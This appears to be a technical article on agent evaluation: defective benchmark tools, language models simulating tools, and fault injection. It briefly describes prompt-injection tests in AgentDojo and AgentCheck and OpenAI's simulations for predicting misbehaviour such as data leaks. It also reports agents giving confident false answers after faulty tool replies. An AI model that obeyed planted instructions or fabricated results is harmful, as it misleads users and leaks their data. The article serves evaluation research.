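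Without the reactivation, only 312 of the 1,120 runs passed with the original tool, and none passed with the repaired tool. The other runs with the original tool failed because the line was still suspended at the end, which broke conditions unrelated to the purchase.

The researchers altered 1,120 solutions, but that number doesn't measure how many tasks or published scores the defect has affected. τ²-bench's own results use only about 114 of the tasks. The altered runs also follow a fixed script, whereas a live agent that received the repaired tool's error could reactivate the line, add the data and pass. The experiment establishes that the grader can't distinguish a permitted purchase from a forbidden one in runs like these, but not that live agents ever act this way.

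τ²-bench's airline has a different defect, which is harder for a grader to detect. When an agent cancels a reservation, the tool doesn't release the seats. A log line admits this with the words "Seats release not implemented!!!", but the agent never sees the log. Since nothing that the agent can read promises to release the seats, the researchers don't count this among their main findings.

The airline's grader compares the whole database with the one that the reference solution produces. The reference solution uses the same faulty tool, so the seats remain taken in both databases and the two match. State-based grading can't detect a fault that is also present in the expected state. An evaluator could avoid this by writing the expected state by hand or by testing the tools separately.

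No reference solution triggers the seat defect either. The researchers added a booking and its cancellation to six airline tasks, and the repaired tool released the seats, unlike the original. The benchmark marked the runs as failed with both tools, because the extra booking already made the database differ from the expected one.

### Five of AgentDojo's 25 tools

AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The agents work with simulated bank accounts, Slack channels, travel bookings and calendars. Bellibatlu and colleagues extended their audit to all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data, and found that at least five don't work as described.

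| Tool | Promised | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `update_scheduled_transaction` | can change whether a payment recurs | turns recurrence on but never off, and reports an update either way |
| `update_user_info` | updates the account details supplied | ignores empty values |
| `reserve_car_rental` | books a car until a given time | confirms the end time but doesn't store it |
| `invite_user_to_slack` | sends an invitation to the user's email address | never uses the address |
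| `cancel_calendar_event` | removes the event from the calendar | marks the event as cancelled but still lists it |

The payment tool shows how easily this happens. In simplified form, its code reads:

```
if recurring:
    transaction.recurring = recurring
return "updated"
```

The programmer probably meant the first line to check whether the agent had supplied a new value. But if the agent supplies False to stop a recurring payment, Python treats the condition as unmet and skips the change. The agent has made the correct call and received a confirmation, but the payment continues. A transcript-based grader would pass this agent, while a state-based grader with a correct expected state would fail it, even though the tool was at fault.

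These defects may have had little effect on AgentDojo's scores. The reference solutions for four tasks call the payment tool, but they change the amount or the recipient, not the recurrence. No task uses the car-rental tool.

The count of five is a minimum because the checker crashed on three tools that take lists as arguments, which it couldn't handle. The researchers found by reading the code that one of these, a tool for adding people to a calendar event, includes a promise to email them but has no way to send email. They didn't count it because the checker hadn't confirmed the problem.

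The other 17 tools passed, but that is weak evidence that they work. To measure how much the checker misses, the researchers planted 51 defects in real benchmark tools. The checker detected 11 and missed 33, and the remaining seven tests gave no usable result. For 29 of the 33 misses, the contract contained a relevant condition, but no test call revealed the defect. Some of the planted changes may not have affected the tools' behavior.

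False alarms were less common. All 25 of the checker's reports on planted defects, including some in a small practice environment, were correct. But it flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. In one, a tool set a reservation's number of bags to the number it already had, and the checker took the unchanged state as a sign that the tool had ignored the argument.

The AgentDojo count of five in 25 covers the whole set of tools, but it can't serve as an estimate for other benchmarks. The researchers included MedAgentBench and τ²-bench because they already knew of defects in them.

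The researchers found all eight defects in the original audit without the checker, seven by reading the code and one with a simple scan for suspicious patterns. The checker itself found the cancelled calendar event, which nobody had suspected. A developer with a small fake should therefore begin by reading the code of every tool that changes data and identifying which line makes each success message true.

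On 12 September 2026, the researchers sent their findings and proposed repairs to the maintainers of MedAgentBench, τ²-bench and AgentDojo, and on 24 September they added the later AgentDojo results. MM-ToolSandbox doesn't accept outside reports.

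## Can a language model stand in for the tools?

A language model can write tool results that look real, but it often gets wrong how a tool call changes the system's state. In one experiment, a model that compared real and simulated coding sessions did no better than chance at picking the real ones. In another, seven leading models predicted the correct new state for only 10 to 23% of the calls that changed it, even though their prompts included the tool's code. A simulator can therefore be good enough for an evaluation that needs believable replies but unsuitable for one that checks what the agent changed.

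A language model can emulate tools without anyone having to program each one. The approach goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. It used one language model to emulate the tools and another to check the runs for unsafe behaviour. Later projects included StableToolBench, which used a simulator to replace web services that no longer worked, and Simia (2025), which used one to generate tool replies for training agents. Another, *Gecko*, lets an agent try out its calls on simulated tools before making them for real.

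### What the simulator receives

Laskar and colleagues published a sanitised version of the prompt they used to simulate customer-support tools. It has five inputs. The table shows them for the renaming task, when a careful agent has written report.txt and is reading it back before deleting the draft.

| Input | Content for the file agent |
|---|---|
| Tool name and schema | `read_file`, which takes a path and returns text |
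| Arguments | path = "report.txt" |
| Scenario state | draft.txt and report.txt both contain "Sales rose in May." |
| Conversation history | the user's request, the three earlier calls and their results |
| Failures to simulate | none |

Under the instructions, the model must check the arguments against the schema and the scenario state. It must then return a realistic result if the call is valid, or an error the agent can recover from if it isn't. It must also leave the scenario's hidden notes out of its replies, because the agent could learn from them what to do. The last input allows fault injection, so the evaluator can simulate an outage without causing one.

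*Gecko* divides this work into separate steps:

1. Fixed rules check that the tool exists, that all required arguments are present and that they have the right types.
2. A helper model looks for errors that the schema can't express. A stock-price tool may accept any text as its argument, for example, but need the ticker AAPL and not the name "Apple Inc."
3. The helper model writes the result from the call, the tool's schema and a summary of the current state.
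4. The helper model updates the summary.

In a test with three helper models, the rules caught every formal error, and the helpers caught 63 to 71% of the errors in meaning. Neither step rejected a correct call. About a third of the errors in meaning got through, so an agent that asked for the price of "Apple Inc." might receive a number from the simulator where the real service would have returned an error.

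The simulator's reply must also have the format that the agent's program expects. An evaluator can include the schema in the prompt and have a program reject any reply that doesn't fit. Some model providers can also restrict the output to a schema as the model writes it. Neither method checks whether the content is correct. For example, if a tool counts the lines in a file that has three, a simulated reply of 1 would fit the schema but be wrong.

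### Keeping track of changes

A simulator needs some way to take earlier calls into account. It can get the state from one of these sources:

- **The conversation history.** The model reads all the earlier calls and works out the current state anew each time. If it made a mistake in an earlier reply, that reply is now part of the history and can mislead it again.
- **A written summary.** In an example from *Gecko*, the summary reads "apples in cart: 3" before the agent removes an apple and "apples in cart: 2" afterwards. When the developers left out the summary, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard's basic multi-turn tasks fell from 72% to 68%.
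- **A structured record.** The model lists the changes that a call should make, and ordinary code applies them to a stored copy of the data.

Liu and colleagues use a structured record in EnvSimBench. In their notation, slightly simplified, a model *M* receives the state *s*, the call *a* and the tool's code *c*:

(ô, Δ̂) = M(s, a, c)  and  ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂).

The hats mark predictions. The model predicts the reply *ô* and a list of changes *Δ̂*, and a program applies the list to *s* to get the predicted new state *ŝ′*. For `write_file("report.txt", "Sales rose in May.")`, the list should have one entry, adding report.txt with its text. Anything not on the list stays as it was, so draft.txt is kept without the model having to mention it. But if the model leaves out a change, the stored data will be wrong from then on, and later replies will be based on that data.

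### Predicting the state after one call

EnvSimBench measures how often this prediction is right. Liu and colleagues began with 191 environments written in Python, such as a system for managing investment funds. GPT-4o-mini acted as an agent in each for up to 30 steps. For every call, a program ran the real code and recorded the reply and the environment's state before and after. The researchers then chose 400 calls from 167 of the environments.

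Seven models each received every call, together with the exact prior state and the tool's code. A predicted state counted as correct only if all of it matched the recorded new state. The researchers scored the predicted reply separately, and it had to match the real one character for character. The table shows the seven models' lowest and highest scores for predicting the state.

| Changes made by the call | Number of calls | Correct new state |
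|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

For all calls with at least one change, scores ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 23% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. For calls with five or more, they ranged from 2.7% to 12%, which Liu and colleagues describe as near zero.

The scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because a program that always predicted "no change" would get 100% there. The same program would get 25% on the whole benchmark, where the best of the seven models got 42.3%.

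The scores rise again in the last row because some calls make many changes that follow one pattern, and these are much easier to get right than five unrelated changes. In one case, a call blocks ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar. The model only has to continue the list of dates, and all six models in the researchers' analysis of that case got it right.

A call to check a one-time login code shows the difficulty. It changes five fields in three records, including the time of the check. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right reply, but none predicted the right state. Qwen came closest, identifying all five fields but getting the time wrong by 34 seconds. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes.

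Models also missed records that a call creates as a side effect. When an agent returns a piece of equipment, for example, the tool updates four fields and adds an entry to a log. Only GPT-5.4 got the four fields right, but it gave the log entry the wrong identifier. For calls that should have made at least three changes, including adding a new item, 68 to 79% of the models' failed predictions left out the new item.

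Some errors contradicted the information in the prompt. One call marked as complete a task that the state listed as in progress. DeepSeek returned an error saying that the task was already complete, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned one saying that it depended on another unfinished task, and MiniMax-M2.7 returned one saying that it couldn't be found. In another case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. The tool's code contained none of these restrictions. An agent that received such an error would look for a mistake it hadn't made.

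### The right reply with the wrong state

An invented error appears in the transcript, but the agent has no way to notice a failure where the reply is exactly right and only the state is wrong. This second kind of failure was the usual one for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Liu and colleagues write that, for these four models, the reply was right in 50 to 64% of the failures with three or more changes. Their detailed results for calls with three to six changes imply a higher range: 61% of failures for Gemini, 70% for GPT-5.4, 75% for DeepSeek and 79% for GLM-5. The published range seems to be a share of all calls with three or more changes, including those where the model got the state right. By either count, a correct reply is poor evidence that the simulator has updated its data correctly.

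Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had the opposite problem. They often returned only the message from a structured reply, such as "Security not found", without the field that marks the call as failed. Claude matched the real reply for 15% of the failed calls, though it predicted the state correctly for all of them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that such models might be safer simulators, because a monitoring program could use the mismatched replies as a warning. But the program can detect a mismatch only if it has the correct reply, and an evaluator who had the correct replies wouldn't need the simulator. A schema check could still catch a missing field, but it wouldn't show whether the state was wrong.

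### How far to trust the EnvSimBench scores

The strict matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. No model can know exactly when a program will run, so a prediction that includes a timestamp almost always fails. Timestamps and other values that a program generates as it runs appeared in 23 to 28% of the failures with three or more changes.

GPT-5.4 correctly simulated 48 of the 250 calls with three or more changes (19%). About 57 of its failures involved a generated value. Counting all of these as correct would raise its score to about 42%, which is an upper bound because some of them contained other mistakes too. None of the other five models in this breakdown would score higher with the same adjustment. In a real evaluation, ordinary code can add the time and any generated identifiers, so the simulator doesn't have to guess them.

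Some of the groups are also small, with only 25 calls that make exactly one change, 20 failed calls, and as few as four calls in some groups with more than seven changes. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The models predicted the state correctly for 53 to 81% of calls with one change, 22 to 39% with two and 1 to 6% with five. The small sample therefore doesn't explain the decline, although the scores again rose somewhat at seven changes.

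The main results come from models that answered without first reasoning at length. With reasoning switched on, models scored between 19% and 24.7% on calls that changed something. DeepSeek improved from 10% to 19%, but the top score rose by less than two points. Models released since then may do better.

Training on the task helped when calls made few changes. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples from environments outside the benchmark. It predicted the state correctly for 58% of calls with one or two changes, compared with 50% for the best of the seven large models. For calls with five changes, it was correct 2% of the time.

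In other respects the benchmark is easier than real simulation. Each model received the tool's code, and anyone who has the code can usually run it. A simulator is most useful when the code is missing and it has only a description to work from. Liu and colleagues note that tools with unstated rules would need separate validation.

Each model also received the correct state before every call, so its mistakes couldn't accumulate. The best score for a single change in the original set was 72% per call. At that rate, a simulator would get both of the renaming task's changes right in only about 52% of runs. Simple file operations are probably easier to simulate than the changes in that set, but longer tasks have many more changes.

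### OpenAI's simulated coding sessions

A different test checked only whether simulated sessions looked real. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how, before releasing a new model, OpenAI estimates how often it will misbehave. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model and replaces the last response with one written by the new model.

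This is harder for a coding agent, whose last turn may include many tool calls. To run them faithfully, the researchers would have to rebuild every file and online service as it was at that moment. If the unreleased model used the live systems instead, it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaking data or damaging something. They therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent, each with a complete copy of the code.

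The simulator could use four additional sources:

- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce problems from the original session, such as a service that was briefly down.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a container with the right version of the project, including files that nobody had yet added to version control. It can run the agent's commands there and return the actual output, as long as they don't need the network or other outside data.
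- **A database of past calls.** The simulator can look up what a tool's replies normally look like.
- **Read-only access to online services.** The simulator can look up what a network request would probably have returned without changing anything.

Williams and colleagues tested the realism of the results in these steps:

1. They took the beginning of a real session, in which the agent was GPT-5.4.
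2. GPT-5.5 continued from that point with simulated tools.
3. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, received the shared beginning and both endings in random order, and had to pick the real ending.

The simulation won a comparison when the discriminator picked the wrong ending, so it would win half the time if the discriminator were guessing. It won 11.6% of comparisons without the four sources and 49.5% with all of them. Each source that the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

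The discriminator could detect some simulated endings, since it picked the real ending 88.4% of the time when the simulator had no additional sources. The researchers had also improved both prompts over eight rounds, alternating between making the simulator more convincing and making the discriminator more perceptive. But both used GPT-5.4, so they may have had similar blind spots, and a person or a different model might have noticed something the discriminator missed.

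The two endings also came from different agents, so the discriminator could have recognized GPT-5.5's writing style. That makes it harder to tell how much of the 11.6% was due to poor tool results. The difference between agents doesn't explain the rise to 49.5%, because the only intended difference between the two conditions was what the simulator could use.

The higher figure also comes from a simulator that could run commands in a real copy of the project and used a language model to fill in whatever the copy lacked. If the agent ran the project's tests, for example, the simulator could return their actual output instead of inventing it. The figure therefore doesn't show what a language model can do alone.

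### Looking real and being right

OpenAI's 49.5% and EnvSimBench's 10 to 23% don't conflict, because they measure different things. OpenAI's discriminator judged the text of a session, while EnvSimBench checked the data behind the text, so a simulator can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

The discriminator never receives the state. In the login example, six models returned the right confirmation but the wrong data. A discriminator that read the confirmation could not detect the error, because the real tool would have returned the same words. The error would appear only if the agent later used a tool that read one of the wrong fields, and many sessions end before that happens.

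Many replies can be believable when only one is correct. If an agent asks how many lines a sales file has, 398 and 412 look equally realistic. The discriminator can't count the lines, and the other ending may not include the same question. The discriminator can reject a reply only if it seems odd or contradicts something else in the session.

A simulator's wrong answer could even be more convincing than the correct one. Agent A replaced the two original lines of notes.txt with "Book the room." If it then checked the file's line count, the correct result would be 1. A simulator given the user's request for an extra line might return 3, the count expected if the line had been added. The agent would then tell the user that the file was fine.

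The reverse can happen too. In EnvSimBench, Claude's replies predicted the right state but lacked the usual structure, which a discriminator would probably notice.

### When believable replies are enough

Believable replies are enough when the evaluator only needs to know what an agent tries to do. For example, a test might check whether an agent will email a customer's password to a stranger. The simulated inbox has to be realistic enough for the agent to behave as it normally would. Once the agent calls the email tool with the password, the evaluator has the answer, whether or not the simulator would have stored the message properly.

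ToolEmu and OpenAI's deployment simulation both test for this kind of behaviour. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as both the original and the new agent, various kinds of misbehaviour occurred at similar rates in the simulated and real sessions. They also checked how often simulated conversations were recognisable as tests.

Even here, a false reply can affect the result. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. If a simulator rejected valid requests, as several models did with the wildlife sightings, the agent might look for a way around a rule that doesn't exist. The evaluator would then overestimate how often the agent breaks rules. This is one reason to give the simulator the original session, which shows which failures occurred.

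The table compares some common questions.

| What the evaluator wants to know | What the simulator has to get right |
|---|---|
| Does the agent try to send private data to a stranger? | believable replies up to that call |
| Does the agent refuse a forbidden request? | believable replies up to the refusal |
| Does the agent try again after a temporary error? | a realistic error and a suitable reply to the next call |
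| Does the agent notice its own mistake when it checks its work? | the actual effects of its earlier calls |
| Has the agent completed the task? | every part of the state that the task depends on |

The last two questions need correct data, as in the notes.txt task. If the simulator records the wrong state, a state-based grader may penalise the agent for the simulator's mistake or give it credit for a change it didn't make.

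But the simulator doesn't always need to get every field right. *Gecko* used the official grader to label GPT-4o's solutions to the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks as successes or failures. A language model then judged the same solutions, first with results from the benchmark's real tools and then with simulated ones.

| Tool results | Successful solutions accepted | Failed solutions rejected |
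|---|---|---|
| Real | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| Simulated | 91.3% | 87.5% |

With simulated results, the judge's accuracy fell by about five points on successful solutions and did not fall on failed ones. This is much better than one might expect from the EnvSimBench scores, probably because the judge used a short checklist. If the task is to move report.pdf to a new folder, the judge has to check where the file is but not when the folder was created. The tasks are also relatively simple, and the judge accepted one failed solution in eight even with real results.

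*Gecko* is less suitable for tools that depend on data the simulator doesn't have. For example, the simulator can't tell from a description of an airline's booking tool which flights still have seats. For the airline and shop tasks in τ²-bench, *Gecko* therefore ran the lookup tools on the benchmark's real databases and simulated only the tools that change something. The agent gets correct flights and prices, and its mistakes during rehearsal do no damage.

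But a simulated booking, like MedAgentBench's medical orders, won't be there when the agent looks it up in the real database. An evaluator can avoid this by recording the simulated changes and applying them to the result of every later lookup.

### Simulated tools for customer support

Laskar and colleagues use a simulator on a larger scale. Their benchmark combines 281 mocked Dialpad tools with 500 scenarios based on the work of human support agents. They extracted the typical steps from about 350,000 real conversations and turned them into written instructions for the agent. A language model plays the customer and has no access to the tools, so every call in the transcript comes from the agent.

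They decided against fixed replies because the right result often depends on the customer's account, the company's policy and what has already happened. The same tool can therefore return different results in different scenarios. To keep the replies within one conversation consistent, the simulator uses several kinds of information. Take a customer who asks the agent to change an email address and then to confirm the new one:

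1. The scenario state contains the customer's old address, so the first lookup returns that address and not an invented one.
2. When the agent changes the address, the simulator returns a confirmation and an updated state.
3. At the next lookup, the prompt contains the new address and the conversation so far, including the change.
4. A cache stores replies for reuse, which can prevent small differences when the agent repeats a call.

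A cache keyed only on the tool name and arguments would return the old address at the second lookup, just as recorded replay would. An evaluator can prevent this by including the state in the key or clearing the cache after every state change.

Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness either. If the simulator's reply at step 2 included a false rule that the customer needed a manager's approval, its replies for the rest of the conversation could repeat that rule, making them consistent with each other but not with Dialpad's real tool.

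The benchmark grades the transcript. A rule-based check tests whether the agent called all the required tools and recovered after calling any unavailable ones, and whether the conversation ended. Five language models then judge whether the agent solved the problem, followed the instructions and avoided claiming actions it hadn't taken. GPT-5.4 passed the rule-based check in 90.6% of scenarios, but the judges passed it in only 45.0% on average. For Ministral-8B, a small open model, the figures were 86.8% and 10.8%.

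The gap shows that calling the right tools is only a small part of the agent's job. But the judges rely on the simulated results as much as the agent does. If a simulated result wrongly shows a locked account, a sensible agent may transfer the customer to a human colleague. The judges can count an appropriate transfer as a success, and then the agent passes a different test from the one the evaluator designed. If the scenario required another tool after that point, the agent fails the rule-based check because of the simulator's error.

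Laskar and colleagues generated 1,800 candidate scenarios and kept 500 that GPT-5.5 had completed, which probably removed many in which the simulated tools made the task impossible. They acknowledge that the tools remain simulations, and their experiments compare agents and judges but don't test the simulated tools against real ones. An evaluator with access to a test account could run a sample of the calls on the real service and compare its replies and stored data with the simulated ones.

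## Which agent failures never appear when every tool call succeeds?

If every tool call succeeds, a test can't show how an agent handles errors or defective data. With faulty tools, an agent might repeat a call that will keep failing, send a message twice, or present partial data as the full answer. In one experiment with faulty tools, four agents gave confident false answers in 6 to 26% of their runs.

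Evaluators can expose these failures through fault injection, on real tools or mocks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) borrows the idea from chaos engineering, in which engineers cause failures in live systems to check that the service can handle them.

### Three kinds of fault

An agent has to respond to the message it receives, whatever caused the fault. We can therefore sort faults by that message.

| What the agent receives | Examples | A sensible response |
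|---|---|---|
| A refusal | "Permission denied", "Authentication required" | Use another permitted source, or tell the user that the data is unavailable. |
| A temporary error | a timeout, a locked database, an overloaded web server | Try again a few times, after checking whether an interrupted change went through. |
| A reply that looks successful but is incomplete or wrong | half the rows of a table, last year's price | Compare the reply with something else, such as a row count or a date. |

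Missing files and crashed scripts are similar to refusals, because repeating the same call usually won't help. The same cause can produce different responses. If an agent's login has expired, one service may return "Authentication required" and another an empty list. Among the file behaviours described earlier, a read-only file causes a refusal, while a truncated read looks successful.

### Nine faults on real files and databases

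Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, present RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files and permissions, SQLite databases, a restricted shell and a local web server. Its 30 tasks need at least two to seven tool calls each, and every task has a planned way around the fault. A run has these steps:

1. A program creates a new directory with the task's files and databases, and loads prepared data into the web server.
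2. The agent starts work with eight tools, including ones for reading files, querying databases and making web requests.
3. The fault occurs when the agent makes a particular call, which the task specifies by tool name and sometimes by part of the arguments.
4. If the agent repeats the call, a timeout, network error or locked database clears half the time. The other six faults persist.
5. A language model compares the final answer with the known correct one. It labels the run as correct, as a false answer, or as an honest failure, in which the agent reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result.

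The researchers ran four agents three times on every suitable combination of task and fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. The percentage of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to DeepSeek at 63%, but these percentages don't show that Haiku gave false answers in 19% of its runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek.

The next table combines the four agents' results for each fault and shows which part of the system produced it.

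| Fault | Produced by | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded data | intermediate code | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | intermediate code | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | intermediate code | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | web server | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
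| Authentication required | web server or intermediate code | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script failure | intermediate code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or record not found | intermediate code | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | intermediate code | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The 38.3% rate for truncated data probably understates the danger, because the fault altered the data in only 223 of the 324 runs. In the others, the agent never made the targeted call, or the call returned something the fault couldn't degrade, such as a single row. If all 124 false answers came from the 223 altered runs, their false-answer rate would be 56%.

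Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Truncated data accounts for most of that result. Without it, the rates of false answers range from 6 to 16% across faults, a narrower spread than the 6 to 26% across models. They don't give results for their fault-free runs, so the faults may not have caused all of the false answers. None of the four agents was a leading model in late 2026, and stronger ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

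### A revenue total from half the rows

In one run, a truncated read returned half of the rows. The agent added these up correctly and reported $32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750, so the agent's figure left out about a third of the revenue.

The call succeeded and returned genuine rows, and the agent added them correctly, but the data was truncated. The agent didn't check that it had every row, which it could have done by asking for a row count. With a mock that returned the whole table, the same steps would have produced $48,750 and passed, without exposing the missing check.

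Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of such a reply causes the false answers. On 27 tasks with all four agents, they changed only what the tool returned and kept the tool, the moment of the fault and its persistence the same.

| Reply | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
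| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents gave false answers more than twice as often after partial data as after a denial. The empty result had no error message either, but it led to false answers about as often as the denial did. This suggests that agents mostly go wrong when they receive something they can build an answer from. For DeepSeek, the rate of false answers rose from 0% after a denial to 25% after partial data. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 33% to 37%, because the model already gave many false answers after a denial.

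Instructing the agents to report unavailable data and never invent values reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with truncated data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can apply this instruction only if it detects that its data is incomplete.

The researchers also tried a stronger model as a monitor, along with code that checked the agent's figures against the tool results. With truncated data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor activated only after a visible error, so it stayed inactive in 224 of these 324 runs. Recalculating the revenue from the rows the agent had received would also have given $32,000.

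### Do the faults need a real system?

Kaynar and colleagues argue that simulated environments, with files in a dictionary and fixed error messages, can't produce the faults or the correct answers that such a study needs. Their set-up weakens this argument. The operating system produces the permission errors, and the local web server produces network and authentication errors for web requests, but intermediate code produces the rest, including the truncated data that led to the most false answers. The web server also serves prepared replies. Anyone who writes the data for a mock also knows the correct answer.

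They didn't run the same tasks in a simulated environment, so their results can't settle the question. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Kraishan added faults to the stateful fakes in the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks and ran 1,920 trials with six models. Each fault occurred only once. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

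Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault, while Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers. Both found that agents handle visible errors better than plausible wrong data, and Kraishan found this without using real files or services. Making every call succeed therefore hides many of these failures, but an evaluator can expose them by adding faults to a mock.

State-based grading could still miss failures caused by wrong values. In Kraishan's tests, agents that received a wrong value reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so the fault had no clear effect on the final state. A wrong value that an agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing any stored data.

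### What a mock with faults still misses

A fixed-reply mock could return half of the revenue table to test whether the agent accepts it. But if a careful agent then asked for the number of rows, the mock would return the same half table. A real database would return the full count, and so would a fake that truncated the first reply but kept all the rows.

Simple mocks also can't test whether an agent can fix the cause of an error. RetryRealistic normally blocks `chmod`, a command that changes file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed it on 24 tasks with permission errors, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0% to 4.2%. A mock that always returned "Permission denied" would have hidden DeepSeek's ability to fix the permissions. A fake would show it only if its programmer had implemented file permissions and `chmod`.

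Timeouts raise a different problem, because the tool may have finished the job before the reply was lost. Suppose an agent sends an email, receives a timeout and tries again:

| When the fault occurs | Tool result | Emails after the first call | Emails after a successful retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the email goes out | timeout | 0 | 1 |
| After the email goes out | timeout | 1 | 2 |

The observation *o* is the same in both rows, but the new state *s′* differs. A mock that returns "timeout" and then "sent" can't show whether the customer received one email or two. Retrying `write_file` is usually harmless, because writing the same text twice leaves the same file.

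In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured how often such duplicates occur in a program that carries out an agent's actions. The program acted on a local database and took its actions from saved model outputs, so the results are about the program and not the agent's judgement. When the database's reply was lost or delayed after the change, the simpler versions of the program repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials. The full version, which recorded each action beforehand and gave it an identifier so the database could recognise a repeat, made no duplicates.

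A tool can also fail in the opposite way and confirm a change it never made, as MedAgentBench does with medical orders. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) injected this fault on purpose in τ-bench's simulated airline, suppressing an update to a reservation while still returning a success message. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false message, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, it never received evidence that the message was false.

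An agent could get that evidence by looking up the reservation again. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged this, the number of runs that relied on the false message rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. A stateful fake is enough for this test because it can answer the lookup from its stored data. For timeouts, the fake must also let the evaluator choose whether the fault occurs before or after the change.

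### Repeatable faults in mocked tools

A random fault makes two agents hard to compare, since one may simply have had better luck. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, avoid this with a fault plan for each task. A plan for the file agent might look like this:

```
tool:     write_file
trigger:  second call
fault:    timeout
```

A trigger can also be a pattern in the arguments, or a random draw from a fixed seed, which gives the same sequence every time. The benchmark has 6,800 tasks in simulated databases, search tools, file systems and calendars. The faults it introduces are changed argument schemas, rate limits, timeouts, authorization errors and misleading error messages. Each task also limits steps, calls and retries.

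Sigdel and Baral tested three scripted programs, none of which used a language model. All three completed 25% of the tasks. Two of them could repair some failed calls, which raised their recovery rate on timeout tasks from 0% to 50% but left their success rate on those tasks unchanged at 50%.

The programs completed none of the tasks with authorization errors or rate limits. To pass, a run must satisfy checks on the final state and the number of successful calls. An agent that reported a denied request would fail just as one that invented a result would. RetryRealistic separates these two outcomes, which makes its scores more useful for judging how dangerous a failure is. Sigdel and Baral advise using their simulated results alongside tests on live systems.

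Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, combine fault injection with recorded replay:

1. The agent performs a task with its normal tools, and AgentCheck records every reply.
2. The agent performs the task again. AgentCheck returns the recorded replies but changes exactly one of them.
3. If the developer has a possible fix, the agent performs the task a third time with the fix and the same fault.

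If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, AgentCheck sends it to the real tool, so developers should sandbox any tool that can change something. For comparing models, AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios with fixed replies, ten for each of 12 fault types. Five combinations of model and harness each passed between 77 and 105 of them.

| Group of faults | Examples | Average passed, out of 40 |
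|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | timeout, permission denied | 36.8 |
| Defective data | outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty replies | 19.0 |
| Malicious content | hidden instructions to send data elsewhere | 36.8 |

In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, along with the year. Three of the five configurations still presented the figure as current, while the other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

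Mazumder and Lia then added automatic retries to the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3. It then passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three. On outdated data it passed three scenarios, down from four. Retries would not be expected to help there, because the tool returns no error to trigger them.

The retries also raised its score on permission errors from three to ten, which is less believable. AgentCheck changes only one reply, so the repeated call probably succeeded, whereas in real use a denied request normally stays denied. RetryRealistic's permission errors persist, and its agents rarely got past them. A developer testing a fix with AgentCheck should therefore make sure the fault lasts as long as it would in practice.

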